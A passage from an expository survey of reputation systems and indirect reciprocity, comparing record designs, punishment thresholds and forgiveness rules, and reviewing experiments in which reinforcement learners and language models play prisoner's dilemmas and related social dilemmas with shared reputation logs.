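For g = l, Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation is an equilibrium, as Takahashi does, but that only defection is evolutionarily stable. Takahashi's positive result and Clark and colleagues' negative one are therefore compatible. Under the standard payoffs, agents can sustain cooperation with a first-order record only if they keep following a rule that they gain nothing by following. Fixed programs might keep following it, but agents that learn from their payoffs have no reason to.

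### How much context a record needs

Full standing rules may use more information than is necessary. Clark and colleagues define a second-order record as one that shows what each agent did and what its partner did in the same match, with nothing about the partner's past. Tewolde and colleagues showed language models entries of this type. With such records, strict and coordination-proof equilibria can reach full cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, including the one with standard payoffs.

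In the chain, A expects punishment from C and so defects too. The rule does not count the two defections in their entry as an offence, but it does count A's lone defection in the entry with B. The construction in the proof also puts B in bad standing, because any one-sided outcome counts against both agents. This does little harm when such outcomes are rare. With accurate entries, a rule for the prisoner's dilemma could count a one-sided outcome against only the defector.

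This record distinguishes punishment from cheating only if A defects when C punishes it. If A cooperates instead, by mistake or to harm C, the entry shows C defecting against a cooperator, so C looks like a cheat. Cooperating loses A 1 point, so a self-interested A would not do it deliberately, but a few agents that ignore their own payoffs could frame their punishers this way. A record that included A's standing at the time would protect C.

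Heller and Mohlin are less optimistic about records that show both agents' actions. In their model, where readers see only a few matches, such records support cooperation if g is below (l + 1)/2 and fail if it is higher. When g is higher, future partners must punish a lone defection more than half the time to deter it. This means so many ordinary agents punish that a lone defector is more likely to be an ordinary agent than a committed one. An entry showing two defections becomes the worse sign, because it probably involves a committed agent. Readers therefore defect against agents with such entries, which removes the reason to punish. The standard payoffs also lie exactly on this borderline, since (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

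Their best-performing record shows what an agent did when its partner cooperated, but if the partner defected, it shows only the partner's defection. When an agent defects against a defector, its own action is therefore not recorded. With at least two observations, this record supports cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. A market operator could therefore get much of the benefit of higher-order records by filtering the entries it publishes, as long as a reliable observer sees both actions.

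The stricter rules also need more history. If no central registry publishes labels, D has to work out C's standing from raw entries. Under simple standing, any cooperation makes an agent good, so D can stop at the first cooperation it finds. If C defected against A, D checks A's previous entry. If that was a defection against B, D checks B's, and so on until someone cooperated. In a mostly cooperative market this takes only a few steps. Under stern judging, even cooperation is good only if the partner was good, so D must trace the chain back to the first round. One wrong entry in that chain reverses the verdict on C, and readers who hold different entries can disagree about whether C is a cheat.

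The rules rank differently in different simulations. When Xia and colleagues let agents on a grid remember several of a neighbour's actions, stern judging gave the lowest cooperation of the four. However, their agents judged a past partner only by its previous action, so a justified punisher counted as a defector in the next entry, and others could then defect against it with justification. Xia and colleagues also cite experiments in which people did no better with standing than with image scoring, because information was imperfect or spread by gossip.

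Honest reports are also harder to get. According to Clark and colleagues, an agent asked only about its partner's behaviour has no reason to lie, since the answer does not affect its own record. With a higher-order record the answer does affect it, because C's good name depends on A being listed as bad. They leave open how a society could collect such information. They class eBay as first-order, because users can't see how a partner's past partners behaved, and Airbnb as a form of second-order system, because users can look up the feedback a partner left about others. ERC-8004's feedback is closer to eBay's. A client's score doesn't show how the client itself behaved, and a seller that turned away a known non-payer can explain why only in a reply.

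## How many recorded defections should trigger punishment

Even a record that separates punishment from cheating contains mistakes. A translation may arrive on time while the server that should log it is down, or a payment may fail because of a bug, and an honest agent is then recorded as defecting. Under grim trigger, other agents punish it for that single entry. Requiring more recorded defections before punishment protects honest agents from such errors, but it also lets a cheat defect a few times without being punished.

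A punishment threshold can apply to several quantities. A lifetime count includes all of an agent's defections. A window counts only defections in recent entries, such as the last ten, so old ones drop out. A share divides an agent's defections by its number of entries. A score goes up when the agent cooperates and down when it defects, so an offender can restore its score by cooperating.

The table gives an example of each. The middle column describes an honest agent when 5% of its entries wrongly show a defection. The last column describes an agent whose entries are all correct and that cheats as often as it safely can. Neither column counts justified defections.

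| Punishment starts at | Honest agent, 5% of entries wrong | Calculating agent, no entries wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 defections in a lifetime | faces permanent punishment after 40 rounds on average | can defect once |
| 2 defections in the last 10 entries | faces punishment in 8.6% of rounds | can defect once every 10 rounds |
| 20% of all entries | faces punishment 8.6% of the time with 10 entries, 1.6% with 20 | can defect just under 20% of the time |
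| a score below 0, on a scale from −5 to +5 | almost never faces punishment | can defect every other round |

Punishing agents when defections exceed a set share of their recorded interactions works badly for newcomers, because a single false defection as the first entry makes their record 100% defections. It is also lenient toward agents with long records. An agent with 200 clean entries can defect 49 times in a row and still be below a 20% threshold.

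### False punishment and free defections

Suppose the window covers ten entries and each entry independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. All ten entries of an honest agent are then correct with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the agent is punished 40% of the time if one recorded defection triggers punishment. Exactly one entry is wrong with probability 0.315, so raising the threshold to two defections lowers the chance of wrongful punishment to 8.6%. A threshold of three lowers it to 1.2%.

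With no wrong entries, an agent facing threshold 2 could defect once every ten rounds without being punished. Under the standard payoffs, it would average 2.1 points a round instead of 2. With errors, the agent is at greater risk because it has already used up the one defection that readers forgive. At least one of its other nine entries is wrong 37% of the time, so it faces punishment in 37% of rounds instead of 8.6%. It gains 0.1 points a round by defecting but loses about 0.26 to the added punishment. At threshold 3, the same habit raises the risk of punishment only from 1.2% to 7.1%, and the agent loses about 0.06 points a round, which is less than the 0.1 it gains.

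Patience matters too, because an agent gains from cheating immediately but bears the losses over the next ten rounds. The last column below gives the lowest δ at which cheating once leaves an agent worse off. The agent starts with ten clean entries, cheats one partner in good standing, and is honest from then on, in a market where everyone else is honest.

| Threshold, out of the last 10 entries | Honest agents facing punishment | Matches in which both cooperate | Lowest δ that deters cheating |
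|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 8.6% | 84% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 98% | none |

With a threshold of three recorded defections, even a perfectly patient agent gains by cheating when its record is clean. It usually has reason to stop once it is one defection short of the threshold, so cooperation does not collapse, but agents then use the margin for error to cheat. These figures also assume random errors, whereas someone who wants to frame an agent can file as many false entries as the threshold requires.

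### Permanent and expiring marks

Counting recorded defections over an agent's whole life is harsh on long-lived agents, because false entries accumulate. Suppose 5% of entries are wrong and two recorded defections bring permanent punishment. Even if every agent is honest, only 31% are in good standing at any time when agents live for 100 rounds on average, and only 4% when they live for 1,000. If only the last ten entries count, the same threshold leaves about 91% in good standing for either lifetime.

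Punishing agents at 14 recorded defections over a lifetime would work as well as the window when agents live for 100 rounds, but a newcomer could cheat 13 times before anyone responded. A newcomer that expects to live for 100 rounds still has reason not to cheat, because each recorded defection brings permanent punishment nearer. The first one gains it 1 point but loses it about 1.3. An agent that plans to leave after a dozen rounds can cheat in all of them without being punished, whereas the window would trigger punishment after two defections.

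Permanent punishment also leaves offenders with nothing to lose by defecting again. In Clark and colleagues' model with second-order records, which show both agents' actions in each match, agents in bad standing have a reason to follow the rules because they can return to good standing.

Once all of an agent's entries have expired, a reader has to decide what to assume about that agent. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) considers treating agents as unknown when nobody has observed them for a while, instead of letting them keep their last reputation.

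### GrimK, a lifetime count without context

*Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) examines how much cooperation a lifetime count of defections can support when the record lists only an agent's own actions. Its GrimK strategies are the cutoff rule introduced earlier, under which two agents cooperate only if both their counts are below K. An agent's count rises when it defects, even to punish another agent, and with probability ε (epsilon) it also rises when the agent cooperates. An agent whose count reaches K stays in bad standing for life.

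Marks spread under this rule because an honest agent gets one whenever it defects against a partner in bad standing, as the rule requires. In an example with δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, K = 1 leaves 24.8% of agents in good standing. With K = 2, a market that starts with blank records settles with 98.6% in good standing. The same market settles at 64.7% if it starts with poor enough records, so one bad period can do lasting damage.

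Clark and colleagues point out that for any fixed K, nearly everyone ends up in bad standing if agents live long enough. Suppose 70% of agents are in good standing and ε is 0.01. An agent avoids a mark only if its partner is in good standing and no error occurs, so it gets one in about three of every ten rounds. To hold the share at 70%, K must be about 37 if agents live for 100 rounds on average and about 370 if they live for 1,000. With ε = 0.1, the first figure rises to about 45. But if K is too high, agents with good records can cheat safely until their marks get close to K.

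Two conditions limit what any K can achieve. Both use the rescaled payoffs from the discussion of first-order records, where mutual cooperation gives 1, mutual defection gives 0, g is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Let μ be the share of agents in good standing.

The first condition is that newcomers must not want to cheat. A newcomer gets 1 from each partner in good standing, or μ per round on average, and a mark from each of the others, who make up 1 − μ of the market. Each mark must reduce its future payoff by more than g, or it would cheat good partners as well. Its average payoff per round over its life is therefore less than μ − (1 − μ)g. This average is also μ², because two agents cooperate only if both are in good standing. Combining these gives **μ > g**.

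The second condition concerns an agent with K − 1 marks that meets a partner in bad standing. Under the rule it must defect, which ends its own good standing. If it cooperates instead, it loses l but may keep its good standing. The chance that it survives to the next round, avoids an error and meets a good partner is x = δ(1 − ε)μ, so keeping its good standing is worth x + x² + x³ + … = x/(1 − x). The agent follows the rule only if l is larger than this, which means **x < l/(1 + l)**. The condition fails if too many agents are in good standing, because the agent then gains more by keeping its own good standing than by punishing.

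When lives are long and errors rare, x nearly equals μ, so μ must lie between g and l/(1 + l). Clark and colleagues prove that a suitable K can bring μ close to any value in that range, and that GrimK supports no cooperation if g exceeds l/(1 + l).

The standard payoffs fail this test, since g is 1 and l/(1 + l) is 1/2. If a lone cooperator still got 0, a lone defector would have to get less than 2.5 instead of 3 for the payoffs to pass. If a lone defector got 2.5 and a lone cooperator −1.5, up to 71% of agents could stay in good standing, and both agents would cooperate in about half of all matches.

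GrimK also fails in the two variants of the standard payoffs for which more elaborate first-order rules reach full cooperation, because it would need g to be clearly below 1 in both. Clark and colleagues show that, with long lives and rare errors, no rule that makes bad standing permanent sustains more cooperation than GrimK, even if it uses the share of defections instead of the number. But GrimK needs very little information, and a small group using a different K does not disrupt it.

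### Look twice, forgive once

GrimK assumes everyone reads the same count. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) instead let each observer form its own opinion of another agent. The observer samples M of the agent's past actions at random and judges the agent good if at least a share q of them look good. With M = 2 and q = 1/2, one good action out of two is enough, a rule they call "look twice, forgive once".

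In the main simulations, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 5. Attempts to cooperate fail 2% of the time, and observers misjudge 2% of the actions they see. Agents that use the rule, called discriminators, compete with unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

The model's equations show why the second look matters. Suppose that everyone is a discriminator and judges actions by image scoring, which counts every defection as bad, even a punishment. Let r be the chance that one agent judges another good. An agent then cooperates with probability 0.98r, and after misjudgements an observed action looks good with probability p = 0.02 + 0.941r. The rule for forming opinions determines where r settles:

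| Rule | Equation | Agents judged good |
|---|---|---|
| One look | r = p | 34% |
| Two looks, both must be good | r = p² | less than 0.1% |
| Two looks, one must be good | r = 1 − (1 − p)² | 99.8% |

If an observer checks only one of an agent's past actions, every error starts a chain of punishments. Checking two actions and requiring both to be good makes this worse, because the observer has two chances to see a bad one. If the observer instead forgives one bad action out of the two, most of these chains stop at the start.

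Michel-Mata and colleagues find that "look twice, forgive once" is stable against both always cooperating and always defecting under image scoring, stern judging, simple standing and shunning. Under each of these norms, agents intend to cooperate more than 99.8% of the time, but 2% of their attempts to cooperate fail.

Under stern judging, a justified defection looks justified only to observers who agree that the victim was bad, and observers with private opinions often disagree. When observers look only once, defectors take over completely, but a second, forgiving look restores enough agreement for cooperation to last. Populations made up entirely of discriminators cooperated at rates above 97.5%, even when some agents used image scoring and others stern judging.

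More information did not always help. When discriminators sampling 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 actions competed at q = 1/2, those sampling two won unless errors were frequent or cooperators gave up very little relative to the benefit they provided. Observers with larger samples judge more accurately and are more likely to see others as good, so agents with coarser judgement can occasionally defect against them and still be seen as good. More forgiving rules evolved when errors were common or cooperators gave up little, and stricter ones when judgements were accurate or cooperators gave up a lot.

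Michel-Mata and colleagues found the rule stable under image scoring, but they tested it mostly against agents that always cooperate or always defect. They also tried agents that ignore reputations and cooperate at random with a fixed probability. Some of those that cooperated more than 80% of the time, but not always, could invade a population in which everyone looked twice and forgave once. The rule's stability therefore doesn't contradict the earlier finding that a first-order record gives agents no strict reason to cooperate under the standard payoffs.

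The standard payoffs, where cooperating takes 1 point from the agent and gives its partner 2, make such exploitation more attractive. By the same equations, an agent facing these observers would do best to cooperate only about 76% of the time, which would earn it about 0.1 points a round more than an honest agent.

A population with mixed standards is harder to exploit. If a few observers demand two good actions while most accept one, agents that occasionally defect lose more than they gain. Heller and Mohlin's agents achieve something similar by randomising whether they defect when they see exactly one defection.

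### Graded scores

Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, keep opinions private but replace the labels "good" and "bad" with a score from −5 to +5. An observer adds 1 for each action that is good under its rule and subtracts 1 for each that is bad. The observer treats any agent with a score of at least 0 as good. An agent with the top score therefore still counts as good after five bad actions in a row, but not after a sixth.

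They applied this scale to the leading eight. Each rule competed separately against unconditional cooperators and defectors in a population of 50. Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 5. Observers saw 90% of interactions and misread 5% of those.

Four rules did well: three each made up more than 80% of the population in the long run, and the fourth made up almost 70%. With two labels, only one rule had reached such a share. Cooperation was almost 90% with the best three rules and stayed above 80% when observers misread 10% of actions. Graded scores help because a single misreading rarely changes an observer's verdict, so observers disagree less often and recover from disagreements faster.

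Under the other four rules, which include stern judging and simple standing, defecting against an agent in bad standing counts as good even when the defector is also in bad standing. Defectors can therefore improve their reputations by cheating each other, and scores cannot fix this weakness.

Michel-Mata and colleagues rate stern judging more highly than Schmid and colleagues do, but they mainly test whether a rule survives once it is common. Schmid and colleagues also count how often it takes over from defectors. The two studies agree more on takeover than they seem to, because "look twice, forgive once" cannot invade a population of defectors either.

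An intermediate number of possible scores worked best. A wide scale protects good reputations from errors, but it also delays the response to real defectors. For one of the four rules, the delay outweighed the protection even with only three scores (−1, 0 and +1). That rule's share of the population fell to 46%, from 89% with two labels. Moving the threshold mattered less. Cooperation hardly changed for thresholds from −2 to +4, and thresholds near the bottom of the scale did more harm than those near the top.

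Schmid and colleagues did not include a calculating agent among the competitors. Under a rule that adds and subtracts equal amounts, such an agent can alternate between cooperating and defecting without its score falling below 0, for an average payoff of 2.5 a round under the standard payoffs. Subtracting more for a defection than is added for a cooperative action would prevent this. If a defection subtracted 9 points and cooperation added 1, an agent could defect in only one round out of ten.

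### When leniency helps defectors invade

A defector that cheats in every round is easier to deter than a calculating one, but even it profits if the punishment threshold is high enough. Suppose it enters an honest market with accurate records and a lifetime count of K. Compared with an honest agent, it gains 1 in each of its first K rounds and loses 1 in every later round, so it does better over its life if δ^K is less than 1/2. For K = 1, this gives the familiar cutoff of δ = 1/2. Patient markets can be much more lenient, since the defector comes out ahead only from K = 4 at δ = 0.8, K = 7 at δ = 0.9, and K = 69 at δ = 0.99.

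Being strict is also risky, because discriminators may start to reject each other. In Xia and colleagues' simulations, a discriminator scores its partner between 0 and 1 based on the partner's last few actions, with extra weight on the latest, and cooperates if the score exceeds a minimum. Raising the minimum reduced cooperation under most of their rules. It increased cooperation under simple standing, probably because so many actions count as good under that rule that even defectors would exceed a low minimum.

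Their approximation for image scoring gives a more exact condition. If the population starts with equal numbers of discriminators, unconditional cooperators and defectors, and the minimum is below about 0.5, discriminators displace the defectors when the benefit of cooperation is more than twice its cost. With the standard payoffs, the benefit is exactly twice the cost.

Unconditional cooperators are the most lenient agents, and in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations they let defectors return. But *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017) found that they can coexist stably with discriminators when observers judge privately.

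Agents can also forgive defections at random instead of counting them. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* describes "generous scoring", which always approves of cooperation and forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the partner. Under the standard payoffs, it forgives half of defections. A calculating agent can't plan around this rule because it can't predict which defections will be forgiven. But the rule relies on making agents exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so it has the same weakness as Takahashi's equilibrium.

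### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on how often entries are wrong, how many entries agents read and how patient the agents are. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for other combinations of these three factors, again assuming the standard payoffs and a shared record that does not count justified defections as offences.

| Entries wrong | Entries read | Threshold | Honest agents facing punishment | Lowest δ that deters cheating |
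|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1 | 2.0% | 0.63 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 9.6% | 0.53 |
| 1% | 10 | 2 | 0.4% | none |
| 5% | 2 | 1 | 9.8% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 20 | 3 | 7.5% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 19% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 26% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 7.0% | none |

When only 1% of entries are wrong, agents should punish a single recorded defection. With a threshold of two, honest agents would almost never be punished, but an agent could defect once with little risk because an error would rarely add a second defection to its record. When errors are more common, a threshold of one on a long record punishes too many honest agents. Agents checking the records can then either raise the threshold or read fewer entries.

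Reading fewer entries is often better. If 5% of entries are wrong, punishing any defection in the last two entries wrongly punishes honest agents 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for punishing two or more defections in the last ten. But the two-entry rule deters cheating once δ reaches 0.70, while the ten-entry rule deters it only once δ reaches 0.94. Punishing three or more defections in the last 20 entries lowers the false punishment rate to 7.5%, but this rule works only in a market where agents expect to live for about 50 rounds or more.

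This strict two-entry rule is the one that fails completely in Michel-Mata and colleagues' model. In that model, punishments can look like offences and observers disagree about who deserved them, so an agent following the rule keeps starting new rounds of punishment. With a shared record that shows the context, punishment ends when old entries expire. Agents without such a record have to forgive some of the defections they see and accept that calculating partners will exploit this.

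## What learning agents and language models do with accurate records

So far, researchers have given agents a rule for reading records and then checked whether an agent could do better by breaking it. AI agents often start without such a rule. A reinforcement learner has to find one by trial and error, and a language model has to infer one from its prompt. Theory shows that good rules exist, but these agents may not find them, even when the records are accurate.

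### Reinforcement learners with a reputation bonus

*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) describes an older line of research in which a third party judges every agent by a fixed norm and shows everyone the result. One example is *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, Garcia and colleagues, 2021). In Wu and Silva's experiments, the learners instead form opinions of one another. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) brought fairness into research on learners with reputations.

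Fifteen agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Before each round, a random draw seats them at three tables of five. Each agent picks one action, plays it against the other four at its table, and receives the average of the four payoffs. An episode lasts 1,000 rounds. Each agent learns separately with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each action.

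An agent's opinion of another player in its group rises when that player cooperates, and falls when that player defects while the agent cooperates. If both defect, the opinion stays the same. Agents then average their opinions with those of others within a certain distance. Wu and Silva varied this distance. Before acting, each agent sees its own reputation and its opinions of the four agents it is about to play.

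With reputation, agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds. Without it, they learned to defect almost all the time. How far opinions spread made little difference. Wu and Silva suggest that gossip adds little because each agent watches four others in every round and the tables keep changing, so agents soon have first-hand knowledge of most of the group. Another likely reason is that an agent's reputation averages the opinions of all 14 others however far opinions spread, so the distance changes what agents know about their tablemates but has little effect on their own reputations.

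Each agent's reward also includes its own reputation, which lies between −1 and +1 and is added to its payoff in each round. This addition is large enough to make cooperation worthwhile even if no agent ever reacts to another's reputation. If everyone else cooperates, an agent that always cooperates gets 2 + 1 = 3 a round in the long run, while one that always defects gets 3 − 1 = 2. If everyone else defects, both get 1 a round. The defector gets 1 + 0, because nobody judges it, and the cooperator gets 0 + 1. Once a few others cooperate, cooperating gives the higher reward.

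In a market, a good record helps its owner only if later partners treat the owner better because of it. Wu and Silva's experiment does not test whether learning agents would do that for one another. The comparison group had neither the bonus nor the opinions, so the bonus alone could explain the 95%. A run in which agents saw the opinions but learned only from their payoffs would show whether the record was enough. Even then, punishment would be crude, because an agent that defects to punish one tablemate also defects against the other three.

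A developer who trains every agent in a system can still add the bonus, but companies that bring their own agents to a shared market have no such reason to do so.

Wu and Silva's other game, Harvest, gives some evidence that learning agents use what they know about others. Ten agents gather apples, which grow back at a rate that depends on how many remain nearby and never grow back where none are left. An agent can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. With reputation, the average harvest exceeded 110 apples per agent. Without it, the average peaked at about 67, then fell to about 50 as the agents learned to strip the field.

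Firing at an agent in good standing lowers the shooter's reputation, but firing at one in bad standing does not, as with a justified defection. When opinions reached everyone, agents aimed most consistently at those with bad reputations, partly because of the bonus, since firing at the wrong agent lowers the shooter's own reward. Harvests were also less equal when opinions reached everyone. Wu and Silva suggest that the whole group could then identify an agent with a bad reputation and keep removing it from play, leaving it little chance to recover.

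### Language models in four social dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues offered no bonus for a good reputation and told each language model to maximize its own points. They tested five models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash. Their results list six models because they ran Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

The models played four games:

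- **Prisoner's dilemma.** This game used the standard payoffs.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. The cheaper one profits at the other's expense, so each has reason to undercut until both charge $2.
- **Public goods game.** Three agents decide whether to pay into a pool that returns only half of each contribution to the contributor.
- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

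Tewolde and colleagues set the continuation probability δ to 0.8. They ran 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight, to reflect the chance that play would have ended by then. Each model made more than 8,000 decisions.

When partners changed every round, the models received one of two records. The shorter one showed what both sides did in the partner's last three matches. The longer one added the earlier matches of the agents the partner had met and of those agents' own partners, the kind of information higher-order rules use.

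The table gives average payoffs across all four games. A score of 0 is the payoff if everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Setting | Score |
|---|---|
| Single round, no mechanism | 0.07 |
| Same partner every round | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, shorter record | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, longer record | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

The last two settings are alternatives to records. A mediator is a third party that plays for the agents that delegate to it, and it can cooperate only if the others delegate too. A contract commits agents to payments that depend on what they do. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

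In single-round games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. With changing partners, the shorter record closed about a quarter of the gap between that result and full cooperation, and the longer one about a sixth. This difference may be due to chance, because the margins that Tewolde and colleagues report (0.14 and 0.10) are larger than the difference. If it is real, extra context made the models less cooperative, although the theory of punishment suggests that it should help. The presentation may be partly responsible, since the longer record gave models more text to process. People may have a similar limitation. Tewolde and colleagues cite research in which simple rules based on a partner's own actions explain human behaviour better than higher-order rules do.

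### The gap between the theorem and the models' behaviour

Full cooperation was possible in all these games. Tewolde and colleagues consider any outcome that is better for every player than an equilibrium of the single-round game. They prove that players can reach this outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium if δ is high enough and the players either keep the same partner or see the longer record. For the shorter record, they prove the same for a Nash equilibrium, a weaker concept that may depend on threats nobody would want to carry out.

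They also show that δ = 0.8 and three visible rounds are more than enough to make cooperation an equilibrium in these games. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cheats gains 1 point but loses about 1.95 in expectation if its next three partners all punish it. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, and the theorem does not predict which one a group will reach.

To sustain cooperation, the models had to cooperate with partners who had good records. Instead, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. All the agents started together, so partners without a history appeared only in the first round, and the models may have cooperated less as play went on, whatever their partners' records. They punished partners who had just defected by defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time.

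They would have had to treat cooperators better to cancel the gain from cheating. If partners look only at the last action, a defection has to lower the next partner's chance of cooperating by 0.625, as in the earlier rule for indifferent agents. If the next three partners all react equally, the required drop in each one's chance works out to about 0.26.

Since the models cooperated with recent defectors at most 20% of the time, they had to cooperate with recent cooperators at least 26% to 46% of the time for cooperating to earn more points than defecting, even in the easier case. If partners looked only at the last action, the minimum was 63% to 83%. In a group below the minimum, a model earns the most points by defecting. Models with low scores may therefore have understood the game and responded sensibly to each other.

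Early defections probably pushed the groups in that direction. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, models other than Gemini 3 Flash free-rode or undercut 50% to 100% of the time. Accurate records then showed these defections to the next partners, who punished them. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that when partners keep changing, a few defectors may be enough to spoil cooperation for everyone.

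The models' written reasoning fits this account. When partners changed, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of their reasoning, an unusually high rate. They never gave reciprocity as a reason, although they occasionally did when they kept the same partner.

Competition between models might change these results. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that score best. With a fixed partner, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.99. They could not run the simulation with changing partners, because a model's score then comes from a mixed group and cannot be separated into results against particular opponents. Their results therefore do not show whether competition would help or eliminate cooperation when partners change.

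### Models that post evaluations to a public log

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports far more cooperation among models that also change partners and pursue only their own payoffs. In the paper's system, ALIGN, the agents write the record themselves. The main test is a donation game, in which a donor can give up 1 point to give a recipient 5. The recipient then posts a message about the donor to a log that every agent can read, choosing one of five tones that range from praise to harsh criticism.

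Nine agents play 36 rounds, no pair meets twice, and each agent acts as donor only four times. The prompt describes the game as endless, with a discount factor of 0.99. In another test, five agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same costs and benefits. All the agents in a run use the same model. The table shows how often they cooperated, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Donation game, no log | Donation game, log | Prisoner's dilemma, no log | Prisoner's dilemma, log |
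|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 0% | 95% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning | 0% | 94% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 91% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 5% | 23% |

On average, the log raised cooperation from about 6% to 86% in the donation game and from 12% to 65% in the prisoner's dilemma. Some of these averages combine runs with very different outcomes. Qwen3's 69% has a standard error of 24 percentage points, close to the maximum possible with five runs, so most of its runs must have ended near full cooperation or full defection. This split is expected because both outcomes are equilibria of the game.

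Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the models were responding to incentives. When the prompt gives a fixed number of rounds, agents have no reason to cooperate, even with a log. With a fixed number, cooperation in the donation game fell from 100% to 0% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning and from 98% to 2% for o4-mini. GPT-4o mini still cooperated 96% of the time, but it had cooperated in 91% of decisions in the prisoner's dilemma without a log, so its high rates are weak evidence for the value of records. The reasoning models generally cooperated more when the discount factor was higher, as theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues found the opposite for δ.

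The agents used the log to identify defectors. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and posted nothing, the others helped it less and less as complaints about it accumulated. Cooperation fell sharply when a single digit, 1 or 0, replaced each message, unless the prompt specified which digit meant a good report. Even with that explanation, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages.

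The prompt supplies some of the reasoning that agents would otherwise have to do themselves. When there is a log, the prompt states that the recipient's message will stay there permanently and may affect how others treat the donor later. It also instructs each agent to consider whether deviating would increase its total payoff. This is fair information about the game, and agents still have to decide how to use it, but it points them to the main reason for cooperating. An agent that sees only a table of past actions has to work out that reason itself. Some prompts also explained how to find an equilibrium, which helped some weaker models but was not the main cause of cooperation, according to Zhu and colleagues.

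### Reputation combined with a choice of partners

Models can also use reputation to decide whom to deal with. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built RepuNet, in which each of 20 agents keeps a written judgement of itself and of the agents it knows, along with a score from −1 to +1. Each agent updates these after meetings and when it hears gossip, then decides which agents to stay connected to, which affects whom it meets later.

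In Ren and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Cooperation over the last five rounds averaged 93% with RepuNet and 9% without it for GPT-4o mini, 95% and 10% for Qwen3 Plus, and 95% and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

GPT-4o mini gave similar results in two other scenarios. RepuNet raised participation in an energy-saving programme from 19% to 85% and the success rate of investment deals from 17% to 98%. In all three scenarios, agents with good reputations formed clusters and left those with bad reputations isolated.

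Gossip contributed little to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which fell only from 93% to 90% without it. When agents could gossip but did not form reputations, cooperation fell to 46%. Most of the benefit therefore came from agents' judgements of partners they had met themselves. In a group of 20 where agents can keep their partners, this is closer to direct reciprocity than to cooperation among strangers who read a shared record.

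Letting agents choose their partners probably helped too. A RepuNet agent can punish a cheat by cutting their connection rather than by defecting, much as agents in Clark and colleagues' model can decline a trade.

Zhu and colleagues criticize RepuNet for including altruistic agents from the start. Ren and colleagues' prompts for the prisoner's dilemma describe ten agents as altruistic and cooperative and the other ten as rational and self-interested. But cooperation fell to 9% without reputation, so altruistic descriptions alone were not enough to sustain it. The ten altruists also cannot account for the 93% rate by themselves. If all agents acted equally often, the self-interested ones must have cooperated at least 86% of the time.

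Even so, the altruists may have been necessary to start cooperation, like the peers that served everybody in some of Feldman and colleagues' simulations. They could build good reputations before anyone else had reason to trust them. A run with 20 self-interested agents would show whether RepuNet works without them.

### Why the results differ

The next table compares the main designs. It covers the prisoner's dilemma in the work of Tewolde and colleagues and of Ren and colleagues, and the donation game in the work of Zhu and colleagues.

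| | Tewolde and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost by cooperating | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Gained by the partner | 2 | 5 | 3 or 4 |
| What agents see | last three matches | all messages so far | own judgements and gossip |
| Choice of partner | no | no | yes |
| Models in a group | several | one | one |
| Goals in the prompt | own points | own long-run payoff | half self-interested, half altruistic |

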